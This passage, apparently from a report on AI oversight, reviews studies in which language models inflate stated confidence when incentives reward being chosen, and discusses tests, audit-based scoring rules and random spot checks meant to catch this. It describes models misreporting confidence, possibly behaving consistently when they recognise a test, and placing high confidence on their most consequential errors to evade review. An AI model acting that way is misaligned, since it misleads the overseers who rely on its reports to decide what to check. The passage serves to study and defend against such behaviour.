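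Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested whether incentives can produce this kind of misreporting. A model earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, even if it failed, though failures could damage its reputation. The researchers told the model its true chance of success each time, so it didn't have to estimate it. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

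They then used real maths questions and compared the confidence the model stated inside the game with the confidence it stated when asked directly. Inside the game, the gap between average confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%, so a map from stated confidence to accuracy fitted outside the game would have been wrong inside it.

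This shows that incentives can distort a model's stated confidence in ways that recalibration doesn't fully repair. It doesn't show that models misreport in ordinary use, where nobody tells them they will earn a fee for being chosen. An evaluator can still test for misreporting by asking for confidence on the same answers twice, once when nothing depends on it and once when a high number avoids review. An ordinary mapping fault should produce similar numbers both times. Similar numbers don't prove honesty, because a model that recognises the test could keep its stated confidence consistent. Evaluators can also compare stated confidence with the model's internal signals.

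Another approach is to give models an incentive to report their confidence honestly. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents inflated their confidence when doing so won them work. It proposes a scoring rule that uses audits to cancel the benefit of exaggerating, and agents inflated much less when they had help calculating their payoffs. But the method doesn't cover collusion or benefits from outside the system, and its guarantee assumes that agents care only about their immediate reward, which wouldn't be true of a model that misreported for some longer-term purpose.

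Oversight that uses random spot checks depends less on the model's motives. Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the confidence scores, as long as the model can't predict which answers reviewers will spot-check. If the model makes its scores uninformative, the confidence threshold for skipping review rises and people review more answers.

However, the guarantee limits only the number of errors that escape, not the harm they do. With a 10% limit, a model could state low confidence on hundreds of trivial mistakes and 99% on the few that matter most. The overseer should require a review of any action where one missed error would be unacceptable, whatever confidence the model states.
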